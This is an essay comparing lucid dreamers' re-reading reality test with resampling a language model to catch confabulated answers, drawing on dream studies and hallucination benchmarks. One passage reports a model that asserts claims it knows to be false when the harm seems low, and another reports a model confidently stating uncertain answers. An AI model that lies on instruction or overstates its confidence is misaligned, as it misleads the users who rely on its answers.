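# Can language models learn to check their own outputs the way lucid dreamers test reality?

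## What a reality test is, and what it means for a model to confabulate

A reality test is an action meant to give one result when a person is awake and another when the person is dreaming. According to Noema's *Living In A Lucid Dream*, people practise several of these tests by day in the hope of repeating them asleep, such as counting their fingers, trying to breathe through a pinched nose, or checking a watch twice to see whether the numbers have changed. In the re-reading test, a person reads a sign, looks away and reads it again. The words stay the same when the person is awake, but lucid dreamers report that they tend to change in a dream.

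Checking a second time can also expose errors by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Since a person has only one birthday, the disagreement alone shows that at least two of the dates were wrong. In fact all three were, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

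A confabulation is a false answer that is arbitrary, in that the model would often give a different one if sampled again. Some dreamers learn to notice for themselves that a sign in the dream has changed. Whether a language model can learn to notice changes in its own answers depends partly on how similar the two cases are, and they are similar only up to a point.

### Lucid dreams and the eye signal

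In a lucid dream, the sleeper knows they are dreaming. Radtke (2025), in *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming*, explains that dreamers usually lack metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts, and so they accept a school inside a dripping cave without question. Most people have a few lucid dreams in a lifetime, if any. The neuroscientist Benjamin Baird told Radtke that about one person in 1,000 has them spontaneously and regularly.

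A story told after waking is poor evidence of what somebody knew while asleep, so laboratories have sleepers signal with their eyes during the dream. Most lucid dreams come in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when the body's muscles go slack but the eye muscles do not (Mota-Rolim, 2020, *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming*). The sleeper and experimenter agree beforehand on a pattern of eye movements, usually left-right-left-right. The sleeper makes these movements on becoming lucid, and electrodes record them. Hearne, in *Keith Hearne's Work on Lucid Dreaming*, dates the first successful signal to 8:07 a.m. on 12 April 1975, at Hull University.

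The signal proves little unless the person is asleep when they give it. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, checked this by recording brain waves, chin muscle tone and a spinal reflex, and all 27 of their lucid trials met the standard criteria for REM sleep. In these trials, six experienced lucid dreamers watched their own dreamed thumb move slowly. Their eyes followed it smoothly, as they would a real object, but moved in jumps when they were awake and only imagined the movement. On this measure, at least, watching a dreamed thumb is more like watching a real one than imagining one. This helps explain why a dreamer might need a test, since a single look may not reveal that they are dreaming.

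Four laboratories later put questions to sleepers, as Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) report in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*. In one session, a 19-year-old who had had only two lucid dreams before signalled that he was lucid, heard "8 minus 6", and within three seconds moved his eyes left and right twice. Participants signalled lucidity in 26% of 57 sessions. Of the 158 questions that followed a signal, they answered 18.4% correctly and 3.2% wrongly, and most got no response. When experimenters tried 379 times in REM sleep with no sign of lucidity, they got one correct answer. Another participant signalled the right answer to "4 minus 0" but on waking remembered the question as "4 plus 0", which illustrates why researchers want signals made during the dream as well as reports afterwards.

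Researchers are still extending the method. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues taught lucid dreamers to signal with sniffs and facial twitches, and 11 people sent 150 reports on whether their dream eyes were open and whether they saw anything. Mota-Rolim doubts that anyone can move their eyes deliberately in pure REM sleep, and suspects that lucid dreaming mixes REM sleep with waking. That dispute is about how to classify the state. It doesn't affect the finding that matters here, that people can know they are dreaming and act on it before the dream ends.

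### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. Picking tokens this way is usually called sampling, the term used in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. One complete answer produced by sampling is a sample.

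A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely answer. Suppose a model treats a date as one token and at temperature 1 gives three possible birthdays probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two samples will then match 38% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and two samples match half the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely date, so every sample matches. The samples match more often even though the model has no new information about the birthday. Anyone who checks an answer by asking again has to set the temperature above 0, or the answer will repeat whether or not anything supports it.

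Even temperature 0 does not quite guarantee that a model will repeat its output. Computers round when they add, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Thinking Machines traced most of the remaining variation to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together changes the order of its sums and so can change the output. Users also cannot always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the temperature a user sends has no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet.

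Kalai and colleagues attribute the spread-out probabilities for Kalai's birthday to the kind of fact a birthday is. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. Their analysis implies that after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text, a model's error rate on birthdays should be at least about the fraction of birthdays that appear only once in that text. If 20% of them appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model could still say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average, and developers tune models to do well on such tests.

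### Other ways of being wrong

People use "hallucination" for almost any false or unsupported statement by a model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, focuses on confabulation. If a model is confabulating, its answer changes when it is asked the same question again with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in generating an answer. The group measures this change with a method called semantic entropy.

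OATML also warns that the method will miss some errors. A model that learned a false fact or a bad way of reasoning in training can give the same false answer on nearly every sample. Asking again only makes this kind of stable error look better supported.

Lies are a separate case, because the model has the right answer but asserts something else. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model) has a mild example. Anthropic found that when this model judges the harm to be low, it goes along with instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false" more often than recent Claude models do. Another sample under the same instructions would probably contain the same claim, so repetition doesn't protect against lies either.

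A model can also misread the user's text. Researchers call an error intrinsic when it contradicts that text, and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has only one. Because the answers varied, a second sample could have revealed a problem, but rereading the text is a simpler check for this kind of error. Resampling can detect an error only when the answer changes between samples, whatever the error's source.

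A model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is confabulating. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### How often the strongest models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience*, an independent test of factual recall, consists of difficult questions from a range of economically relevant fields. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

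A year later the scores are very different. Artificial Analysis ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since the index is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only about 10% without a definite answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it gives fewer wrong answers, although it gives no more right answers than Fable 5.1. It is outside the top three for accuracy, where third place is 66%, so it answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly.

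The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Readers often mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. The rate is roughly 70% for Fable 5.1. In spring 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

Newer models do not always abstain more often. Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 did on factual questions without documents or search, and Anthropic reports that it gives more right answers, more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. Neither these results nor the AA-Omniscience index separates confabulations from stable errors. Fable 5.1's 22% is therefore the most that a second look could catch on those questions. The questions are also hard by design, so we should not expect the same rate in everyday use.

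### Who has compared models with dreamers

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that hallucination is in some sense all that language models do, and called them "dream machines" (quoted in Willison 2023). In his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training text, and people call the result a hallucination only when it is false. Karpathy does not suggest a way to check for false answers in this remark, but if he is right, the same process produces true and false answers, so a detector has no separate faulty mechanism to find.

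Magdalena Paluchowska, a researcher at the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown, came closer in 2026 with *Watching the mind build a world*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. In dreams, hands may have six fingers, then a different number on a second look, and text and clocks change too. Paluchowska likens this to the morphing objects and miscounted fingers in AI-generated images and videos. She suggests that a dreaming brain, which gets little input from the senses, may preserve what a thing means better than how it looks, so a dreamed hand can work as a hand however many fingers it has. The essay discusses pictures and what dreams can teach us about perception, but not language models or repeated questions. Lucid dreamers had already noticed the resemblance. In a forum thread, *AI Art and Lucid dreaming similarities*, a user of early image generators pointed out that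 the programs struggled with hands and text, which dreamers also inspect.

Other work also compares dreams with generative models. *Dream Denoising Model* (Traviezo-Triolo, 2025) uses image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, as a theory of how the brain builds dreams. EUSci's *The Hallucinating Machine* (2026) draws on the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's hypothesis that dreams keep the brain from learning its daily experience too rigidly, and proposes that a model's hallucinations may be a drawback that comes with creativity.

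Kalai and colleagues object to the term "hallucination" because a model's hallucination "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". They are right that giving a wrong birthday involves nothing like seeing. But the comparison with reality tests requires only that content that nothing constrains tends to change when the brain or the model produces it again, which is not a claim about experience.

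### The four steps of a check

Both checks break down into the same four steps, and either can fail at any of them.

1. Start the check. A dreamer has to think of testing while inside a dream that seems perfectly normal, which is why people rehearse by day. With a model, an outside program can resample every answer as a matter of routine, and then nothing has to arouse suspicion. A model that checks itself selectively has to pick out the answers worth checking.

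2. Look again. The dreamer looks back at the sign in the same dream, with the first reading still in mind. A model can answer in a fresh context, a new conversation that does not contain its earlier answer. If it stays in the old conversation, the first answer is part of the text from which it computes the second.

3. Compare. The dreamer needs enough working memory to hold the first wording. The sleepers who did sums for Konkoly and colleagues show that this much is possible. For a model the comparison has to go by meaning, since "3 July" and "July 3rd" are the same answer and "3 July" and "3 June" are not.

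4. Draw the conclusion. A dreamer who sees the words change can conclude that the whole scene is a dream. Two conflicting dates show only that the model is unreliable on that one question. When nothing changes, the inference is weaker in both cases. A dreamed sign may happen to read the same twice. A waking sign holds still because there is paint on metal, outside the reader's head, but a model's answer holds still because training has piled the probability onto it, and training can do that for a falsehood as well as for a fact.

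## What happens when dream text is read a second time

Lucid dreamers reported trouble with print long before anyone tested this. *To Sleep Perchance to Read* (LaBerge, Steiner and Giguère, 1996) quotes several early accounts. Oliver Fox found that dreamed print looked clear until he tried to read it, when the letters blurred, faded or turned into other letters. In 1938, Harold von Moers-Messmer described reading a dreamed newspaper without difficulty until he tried the words backwards. They then had too many letters, and some turned into shapes like hieroglyphs. But when Alfred Embury Brown looked up a title in the index of a dreamed book in 1936, the result seemed quite realistic.

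In 1985 LaBerge proposed re-reading as the most reliable reality test. He based this on his own lucid dreams, in which writing had never stayed the same when he reread it. Other lucid dreamers reported similar experiences, but nobody had measured how often the test works, so LaBerge and his colleagues ran an experiment by post through NightLight, the newsletter of his Lucidity Institute.

### Forty-six dreamers and a sign

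The instructions asked volunteers to find something short to read in a lucid dream, ideally a sign of one to four words, so that they would have no trouble remembering it. They then had to:

1. Read the words aloud.
2. Look away at their hand and repeat the words aloud twice.
3. Look back, intending and expecting the words to be the same, and read them aloud again.
4. If the words had changed, memorise both versions and, ideally, wake up and write a report. If they had not, look at the hand and repeat the words twice more.
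5. Look back again, this time intending and expecting the words to be different, and read them aloud a third time.

Twenty-seven men and 19 women sent back reports. Half of the people whose sign changed at once re-read it again, although the instructions did not ask them to.

| Re-reading | Who did it | Text changed | Text stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 46 | 38 (83%) | 8 |
| Second | 7 of the 8 whose text had stayed the same | 6 (86%) | 1 |
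| Second | 19 of the 38 whose text had already changed | 19 (100%) | 0 |

LaBerge and colleagues conclude that the writing changed within two re-readings for 98% of the volunteers, or 45 of 46. They count everyone except the one person whose sign stayed the same throughout. But another volunteer, whose sign had not changed on the first re-reading, never did the second, so nobody knows whether it would have changed. Only 44 people (96%) saw a change. Excluding the person who stopped early gives 44 of 45, which also rounds to 98%, so the error makes little difference.

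Another inconsistency matters more to anyone who wants to use the test. The report's description of the kinds of change lists nine people who noticed no change, not eight. It also mentions two others for whom the words stayed the same but their position or the ornament around them changed. By that count, the wording changed for 35 of the 46 people (76%), and a dreamer who compares only the words will miss some of the changes in the table.

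### How the words changed

Some changes affected a letter or a syllable, as when "Friday" became "Forday" and "IN PRINT" became "IN PBST". Others kept a similar sound. "Ken Tips" turned into "Tin Lips", and "Choral Even Song" became "Chapel Even Song" and then "Fable Even Song". One stop sign switched languages, from "STOP" to "ALTO". A dreamer who read "Plush Carpets" on a stack of samples noticed their colours, looked back and read "Many Colors". Other changes had no obvious connection to the original text, such as "Security Driving Service" becoming "Parrot 223".

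The stop sign fits The Transmitter's suggestion that dreams may preserve meaning better than appearance. The change from "Colombo" to "Comumumbum" doesn't fit it, because some of the sound survived but the meaning was lost. These examples don't show that dreams reliably preserve any one feature of a text.

The first reading of dream text often influences the next one. "Fable Even Song", for example, makes sense only as a variation on earlier versions of the text. In this respect, the dreamer is more like a model answering again in the same conversation than one answering in a fresh context. Dreamers usually still see the text change, even after repeating the old words aloud twice.

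A check on a model would count "STOP" and "ALTO" as one answer because they mean the same thing. But if the stop sign changes from one to the other between readings, the dreamer has strong evidence of a dream, since the text on a real sign wouldn't switch languages.

### Why dream text does not hold still

A reader has to recognise the letters and their order, group them into words and sentences, and work out a meaning while remembering what came before. LaBerge and colleagues point out that a dreamer also has to construct the page, which already exists for a waking reader. They argue that the more complex a perception is to construct, the more likely a dreamer is to notice a difference from waking life, and reading is very complex.

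Blackmore (1991), in *Lucid Dreaming*, offers a more general hypothesis that the brain builds several models of the world at once, and the most stable one seems real. In waking life that is nearly always the model built from sensory input. A dreaming brain has no such model, only competing ones that come and go. This would explain why the sign changes and why it looks convincing each time, since a model only has to be more stable than the others at that moment. The re-reading experiment does not test this hypothesis against other explanations.

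If the difficulty lies in producing text, familiar text should be easier to read. *What You Cannot Do in a Lucid Dream* (Kahan, Worsley and Blagrove, 1995) reports that Alan Worsley, the lucid dreamer who sent the first eye signals in Hearne's laboratory, found reading difficult in both lucid and ordinary dreams unless the material was familiar and did not have to be created. But "Friday" and "STOP" are very familiar, and both changed in the NightLight experiment, so familiarity can't be enough by itself.

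Looking away probably matters too, because the dreamer then has to produce the text again. Some evidence comes from Hearne's follow-up experiment, *Effects of Performing Certain Set Tasks in the Lucid-Dream State* (1982), in which six people shut out the whole scene by covering or closing their eyes in a lucid dream. Four found themselves in a different scene, one saw the dream start over, and one experienced sleep paralysis. Worsley likewise found that a scene did not come back if he kept his dream eyes closed for too long. A glance at the hand interrupts the scene much less, and may replace only the sign.

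Faulty memory could also explain why the text seems to change. The sign might stay the same while the dreamer forgets how it read, or it might change only in the account given after waking. Repeating the words aloud helps the dreamer remember them during the dream, which is presumably why the instructions insist on it, but the dreamer can still misremember them after waking. The sleeper who answered "4 minus 0" woke remembering "4 plus 0", so people can get this sort of detail wrong. The NightLight volunteers slept at home and reported on paper. In a laboratory, a sleeper could signal "same" or "different" with eye movements immediately after looking back, which would largely settle the matter.

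### What an unchanged sign proves

Suppose a person has no idea whether they are awake, and puts the chance that they are dreaming at 50%. They read a sign, look away and read it again, and it is the same. If waking text always stays the same and dream text does so 17% of the time, the chance that they are dreaming is now

$$P(\text{dream} \mid \text{same}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.17}{0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.15$$

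If the two re-readings are independent, a second unchanged one multiplies the 17% by itself and lowers the chance to about 3%, which is a good reason to look back twice. However, the 17% comes from only eight people. With a sample that small, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 31%, and the chance of dreaming after one unchanged re-reading anywhere from about 8% to 24%.

Independence is harder to check. Of the seven people who tried again after an unchanged re-reading, one saw no change the second time either. That is 14%, close to the 17% that independence predicts, but seven people are too few to rule out a true figure as high as 50%. At 50%, two unchanged re-readings would still leave an 8% chance of dreaming. The 19 volunteers who saw a change both times give some reason to doubt independence. If every re-reading had the same 83% chance of producing a change, there would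 be only about a 3% chance of all 19 seeing one on the second re-reading. Perhaps some people's dreams have steadier text than others, so text that stays the same once is more likely to do so again. It may also be that people who were enjoying the changes chose to carry on, or that expecting a change helped to produce one.

How strongly a changed sign suggests a dream depends on how often people who are awake think they see one change. The experiment had no waking comparison, so nobody knows how often waking readers would misread or misremember the words in the same test. Even a small error rate matters to someone who tests all day, because nearly all of their tests happen while they are awake. Suppose that one test in 100 takes place in a dream, and that a waking reader wrongly thinks the text has changed one time in 100. A single apparent change then means a dream only about 45% of the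 time. A second change raises that to about 99%, if waking errors are independent of each other. A person who thinks they have seen a sign change should therefore look at it again before acting on it.

### Volunteers who already knew

Everyone in the experiment knew they were dreaming before they looked for a sign, so nobody used the test to find out that they were dreaming. The results therefore show how text behaves in lucid dreams. Most dreamers never think to run the test, and one who does may not draw the right conclusion.

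Worsley, for example, used levitation in lucid dreams to check whether he was dreaming, since he could float only in dreams. When he later levitated in an ordinary dream, he felt that he was awake and had really learned to do it. The result indicated that he was dreaming, but he took it as evidence of a new ability. A dreamer who rereads a sign and finds the text changed could similarly suppose that somebody has repainted it.

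The sample is also a problem because the 46 people chose to send in a form, and someone whose sign turned into "Parrot 223" was more likely to do that than someone whose sign stayed the same. Many of them had probably also heard from LaBerge that dream text changes. Both factors would raise the 83% figure, but they probably don't account for most of it, because the changes were so specific and odd.

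### Light switches, hands and mirrors

Other reality tests rely on different things that go wrong in dreams. Hearne noticed from many dream accounts that people often could not switch on a light. He gave the task to eight lucid dreamers, who reported separately so they could not influence each other. For six of them the light would not work properly, and one could not find a switch. The last got the lights on, but only just after she had covered her eyes in the dream, which made the scene disappear. Hearne suggested that the brightness of dream imagery is limited at any moment, and that dreams include some excuse for the light not coming on because it would exceed that limit.

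In Hearne's follow-up, 16 people reported on switching on a light and often found it difficult, as did nine people who tried other electrical appliances. Hearne's proposed limit on brightness doesn't explain why appliances that produce no light would fail. One person in the follow-up also switched on a light without the scene dimming first.

The psychologist Charles Tart reported another exception in *Switching On a Light While Lucid*. Hearne had told him about the failing switches, and Tart thought about it on and off afterwards. A few months later, in an ordinary dream, he flipped a wall switch and many fluorescent lights came on. The room was already fairly bright, so this may not be a fair test of a limit that Hearne thought could vary.

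Rereading a sign would be a better test for dreaming than pressing a light switch, even if switches failed in every dream. Lights also fail in waking life, when bulbs burn out or fuses blow, so a waking person who presses a dead switch should conclude that they need a new bulb. The writing on a real sign is less likely to change between two glances.

There is less evidence about hands and mirrors. The Transmitter's essay describes reflections that look wrong or move out of time with the dreamer, and rings or scars that go missing from a dreamed hand. Lucid dreamers often report these things, but there are no counts to compare with the 38 out of 46. Worsley had taught himself to lengthen his arm in dreams. Once, the long arm he could see extended into the distance while an arm of normal length remained just below it, and he had to work to make sight and touch match again. Hearne also thought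 that the senses might be only loosely connected in dreams, which would help explain a reflection that lags behind the body.

Re-reading a sign is a closer match than counting fingers to drawing a second sample from a language model. People already know how many fingers they have, so one look at a six-fingered hand is enough to show that something is wrong. A dreamer who sees an unfamiliar sign does not know how it should read and can only read it again and compare the two readings. Similarly, someone who asks a model for a stranger's birthday does not know the right answer and can only ask again and compare the two answers.

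### Whether people see what they expect

If dreamers see whatever they expect to see, the re-reading test has a serious flaw, because a dreamer who believes they are awake will expect the sign to stay the same and will see it unchanged.

According to The Transmitter, lucid dreamers often report that wishing for something does not make it appear but expecting it does, so they tell themselves that the thing they want is behind a closed door or in a pocket. The second part of the NightLight experiment fits their reports that wishing is not enough. Volunteers looked in their dreams for writing that would interest them or answer a question. One woman asked how she might find her heart's desire and read "In Hell the twins triumphant in their washing". Nine of the 17 volunteers who had a specific question reported no success, compared with five of the 18 who had a vague one, though a vague question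 is easier to count as answered.

On the first re-reading, people were told to intend and expect the words to stay the same, and 38 of 46 (83%) saw them change anyway. This is the best evidence that expectation does not control the result. It is also the condition closest to that of a dreamer who thinks they are awake, so 83% is a better guide to the test's value than the higher figures for the second re-reading. But people told to expect the words to stay the same may not believe that they will, especially if they have read that dream text always changes.

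The text changed for 25 of the 26 people who tried a second re-reading, this time with the instruction to expect a change. LaBerge and colleagues think intention may have a small effect, but acknowledge that their design cannot isolate it. Everyone who followed the instructions expected the text to stay the same on the first re-reading and to change on the second, so the higher rate on the second might come from the expectation or from looking again. It might also be chance, since the text stayed the same for only one of the 26. An experiment could separate the effects of expectation and repetition by having half the volunteers expect a change on the first re-reading.

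Worsley's experiments with light also suggest that expectation is not a complete explanation. He knew that light switches tend to fail in dreams, so he tried opening a door to let bright sunlight into a dark room. Kahan and colleagues note that he did not expect the sun to fail as a switch might, but the room still did not suddenly light up. Yet he could quickly change the colour of a whole scene by looking through a red sweet wrapper. Something other than his beliefs seems to have made it harder to brighten a scene suddenly than to change its colour.

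A person testing reality may as well expect a sign's words to change when they read it again. This is safe because the expectation may help the words shift in a dream but cannot change a real sign. LaBerge and colleagues recommend re-reading at least twice with this intention. Telling a language model to expect a mistake, however, could change its true answers as well as its false ones.

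## Why dreamers rarely notice that they are dreaming

Unlike the NightLight volunteers, who were already lucid, a sleeper in an ordinary dream has to become suspicious before testing anything. Dreams contain plenty of reasons for suspicion, such as flying or meeting dead relatives, but people usually accept these events while they last. Some wonder whether they are dreaming and decide they are awake. Others realise they are dreaming but still treat parts of the dream as real.

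### Strange events that raise no suspicion

For *Bizarreness of Lucid and Non-lucid Dream*, Yu and Shen (2020) asked 67 students in Guangzhou to describe their most recent lucid dream and their most recent ordinary one. Two judges divided each report into elements, such as people, places and actions, and marked those that were vague, out of place or impossible. On average, 20% of the elements were bizarre in ordinary dreams and 15% in lucid dreams, so the dreams that people failed to recognize as dreams were slightly stranger. Yu and Shen suggest that realizing one is dreaming may depend on how well one can reflect, and that better reflection may also make the dream less strange.

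Schredl (2024), in *Differences in lucid dream reports and non-lucid dream reports*, found the opposite in the diary of a German man who wrote down 12,769 dreams between 1984 and 2019. In 172 of them, the man knew he was dreaming or came close to realising it. A judge found something bizarre in 69% of those dreams, but in only 17% of 172 ordinary dreams of similar length from the same diary. However, the man flew in 59% of the lucid or nearly lucid dreams and 3% of the ordinary ones, and lucid dreamers often fly because they know they can. These figures don't show how often the strangeness came before the insight.

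The diary allows a rough estimate of how often strangeness goes unnoticed. If 17% of all the man's ordinary dreams contained something bizarre, he had about 2,200 strange dreams without suspecting that he was dreaming, compared with 119 in which he knew or nearly knew. That would mean he knew or nearly knew in only about one strange dream in 20. The true share could be higher, because the ordinary dreams used in the comparison were longer than his average dream and so had more room for oddities. It could also be lower, since some of the 119 may have become strange only after he was lucid. Even if the true share were twice the estimate, he would have taken about nine strange dreams out of ten for real.

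### What gives a dream away

Several researchers have asked lucid dreamers how they knew they were dreaming. Gackenbach (1982), in *Differences Between Types of Lucid Dreams*, collected 313 lucid dreams from psychology students over 16 weeks. The students most often cited a general "dreamlike quality". Stumbrys, Erlacher and colleagues (2014), in *The phenomenology of lucid dreaming*, asked 571 lucid dreamers online how their first lucid dream had come about. Adams and Bourke (2020), in *Examining the Triggers of Lucid Insight*, collected 93 reports of memorable lucid dreams from 91 students at the University of Lincoln and summarised a second Gackenbach study, from 1988.

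| Study | Reports | Something odd | Dreamlike quality | Nightmare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gackenbach, 1982 | 313 lucid dreams | 19% | 48% | 15% |
| Gackenbach, 1988 | 136 lucid dreams | 11% | 67% | 18% |
| Stumbrys and colleagues | First lucid dreams of 571 people | 5% | Not a category | 17% |
| Adams and Bourke | 93 lucid dreams | 40% | 13% | 27% |

The figures for oddity range from 5% to 40%, largely because the researchers asked different questions. Many people in the online survey described something in their waking lives, such as stress or a book about dreams. Only 29 mentioned something peculiar in the dream, including two who said a dream character had told them they were dreaming. The answers that Stumbrys and colleagues list add up to 442, so if each person gave one answer, the share among people who answered is closer to 7%. The Lincoln students, by contrast, had to say what "(if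 anything)" made them realise they were dreaming, which invited them to name a clue. They could also name more than one, and about a third did.

These percentages don't measure how likely a strange event is to make someone lucid, because the researchers collected only dreams in which people became lucid. The table leaves out the many strange dreams that nobody questioned. People also gave their reasons after waking, sometimes long afterwards, and may have picked the most memorable detail. In about a third of the Lincoln reports, the trigger was missing or too vague to classify, or the dreamer did not know it.

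Nightmares may help dreamers notice for a different reason. A frightened dreamer wants the scene to be unreal, and in 13% of the Lincoln reports the dreamer had reassured themselves that it was only a dream. Fear can also make someone look more closely. One student ran from an attacker, then turned to face them and saw that the attacker and the surroundings were distorted. Recurring dreams help some people too. In the online survey, 48 people first became lucid through a recurring dream, compared with 29 who did so by noticing a peculiarity.

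### Clashes with waking knowledge

When an oddity did make dreamers lucid, it clashed with what they knew about waking life. Adams and Bourke found no case in which a dreamer became lucid because something was out of place in the dream itself. Three people realised that somebody in the dream was dead in real life. Another was shot by a soldier and noticed that nothing happened. The clue was not always the strangest thing in the dream. One student accepted being in a television series with friends, but became lucid because the house looked different from their own.

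One report comes close to the re-reading test. The dreamer was wearing burgundy velvet stilettos, then looked down again and saw grandmotherly slippers that still had the heel. The dreamer wrote that this "wasn't plausible". The dreamer had to remember the first pair to notice the change, but also had to know that shoes do not turn into other shoes to draw the right conclusion. A dreamer who had forgotten that could have noticed the change and thought nothing of it.

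Likewise, a sign whose words change reveals a dream only if the dreamer remembers that printed words normally stay the same. Many of the other oddities in these reports were noticeable at first glance, as a hand with six fingers would be.

### Doubts that end in the wrong answer

Dreamers usually do not doubt that they are awake. Even in a pre-lucid dream, where the sleeper is critical of what is happening and may wonder whether it is a dream, they do not realise that it is. Blackmore describes the dreamer as asking "Could this be a dream?" and either answering no or never answering.

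In a pre-lucid dream, the dreamer asks whether they are dreaming but doesn't realize that they are. Such dreams are about as common as lucid ones. Schredl cites dream-diary studies of students with no training in lucid dreaming, in which 0.3% to 1.4% of dreams were lucid and 0.6% to 1.0% were pre-lucid. The German diarist did better, with more than 120 lucid dreams and 46 pre-lucid ones. If these figures are typical, people need to be able to answer the question correctly as well as remember to ask it.

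Dreamers can also explain away the evidence. In one of the diarist's pre-lucid dreams, he ran across a department store floor, jumped, and floated up to a ceiling five or six metres high. He believed he was awake and was "constantly amazed" that people could fly while awake. Worsley had drawn the same conclusion from his dream of levitating. Both men noticed the anomaly, but they changed their idea of what is possible in waking life instead of concluding that they were dreaming. A reality test therefore has to include the conclusion, because someone who decides beforehand that changing words mean a dream has less room to invent another explanation.

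Adams and Bourke point to earlier studies in which dreamers called an event implausible, or recognised a dream character as unreal, without realising they were dreaming. Sometimes the realisation comes late. One of their own participants, carrying clean washing upstairs in a dream, felt a need to "check my inventory" as if in a video game. A grey box appeared, and the dreamer decided there was no need to open it. The dreamer realised only on the stairs that this would not happen in real life.

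### Dreaming of waking up

A false awakening is a dream in which the sleeper believes they have woken up. It can seem to settle any doubt, because the dreamer can now explain earlier strange events as a dream that has ended. *Awake or Sleeping?* (2023), a review of unusual states related to sleep, reports a study in which 45% of 974 people had had at least one false awakening. The dreamer typically gets up and starts a normal morning. A ringing phone, real or dreamed, sometimes sets off the false awakening.

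*The experience and impact of living with idiopathic hypersomnia* (2025) quotes a patient with this disorder, which causes excessive sleepiness. The patient described dreaming that they had brushed their teeth, showered, eaten breakfast and dressed for work, then waking up to find they were running late. Nothing in such a dream is odd, so a person who waits for something strange may never become suspicious. A routine test such as re-reading would be most useful here, since the words on a cereal packet can change even when the scene looks normal.

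Feeling awake is poor evidence of being awake. *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep* (2025) reports brain-wave recordings from three false awakenings, all of which differed from recordings made in wakefulness. The three also differed from one another, and they are too few to describe a typical pattern. Foffani (2023), in *To be or not to be hallucinating*, makes a similar point about sleep paralysis, in which people feel awake but unable to move, although recent recordings suggest that their brains are in a dreaming state.

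Some people do realise during a false awakening that they are still dreaming. A Lincoln student dreamed of getting up and going to the kitchen, where the flatmates were ironing while standing on the walls and ceiling. The student realised that the dream was still going on, almost sighed, put everything back in its place, and sat down on the sofa.

### Knowing it is a dream and still needing the keys

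People who know that they are dreaming can still miss what follows from it. Brooks and Vogelsong (1999) recounted a dream in which a lucid dreamer realised that he had left his keys and wallet in a dream house. He made the keys appear in his hand so that he could unlock the door and fetch the wallet. He knew that he could create objects at will, but did not conclude that he could create the wallet too, or that he had no use for it.

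Barrett (1992), in *Just how lucid are lucid dreams?*, examined the lucid dreams of 50 people for four things that follow from knowing one is dreaming:

- The people in the dream are dream characters.
- The objects are not real, so what happens to them will not matter after waking.
- The dreamer does not have to obey the laws of physics.
- The dreamer can remember waking life accurately.

Many reports were too short to judge on all four points. In the longer ones, only about half of the dreamers grasped each point, and fewer than a quarter grasped all four. More experienced lucid dreamers tended to grasp more. Barrett also found dreams in which people understood some of these points without realising that they were dreaming.

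Even experienced lucid dreamers can reason poorly in their dreams. After 397 lucid dreams, Gillespie wrote in *Memory and Reason in Lucid Dreams* (1983) that he never had his normal powers of reasoning in them. He did not know where he was sleeping or what year it was, and he could remember which experiment he had planned less than half the time. He also disagreed with Tart's claim that Frederik van Eeden, who coined the term "lucid dream" in 1913, kept all his normal intellectual faculties in such dreams. Gillespie pointed out that van Eeden had talked to his brother in a dream without at first remembering that the brother was dead.

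Gillespie also could not judge the results of his dream experiments until he woke up. But he accepted that other lucid dreamers might reason better, as the sleepers who did sums for Konkoly and colleagues evidently could. The online survey suggests that forgetting is common. On average, lucid dreamers remembered 49% of the actions they had planned while awake and carried out 44% of those they remembered, which implies that they completed about one planned action in five.

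### Why a dream passes for reality

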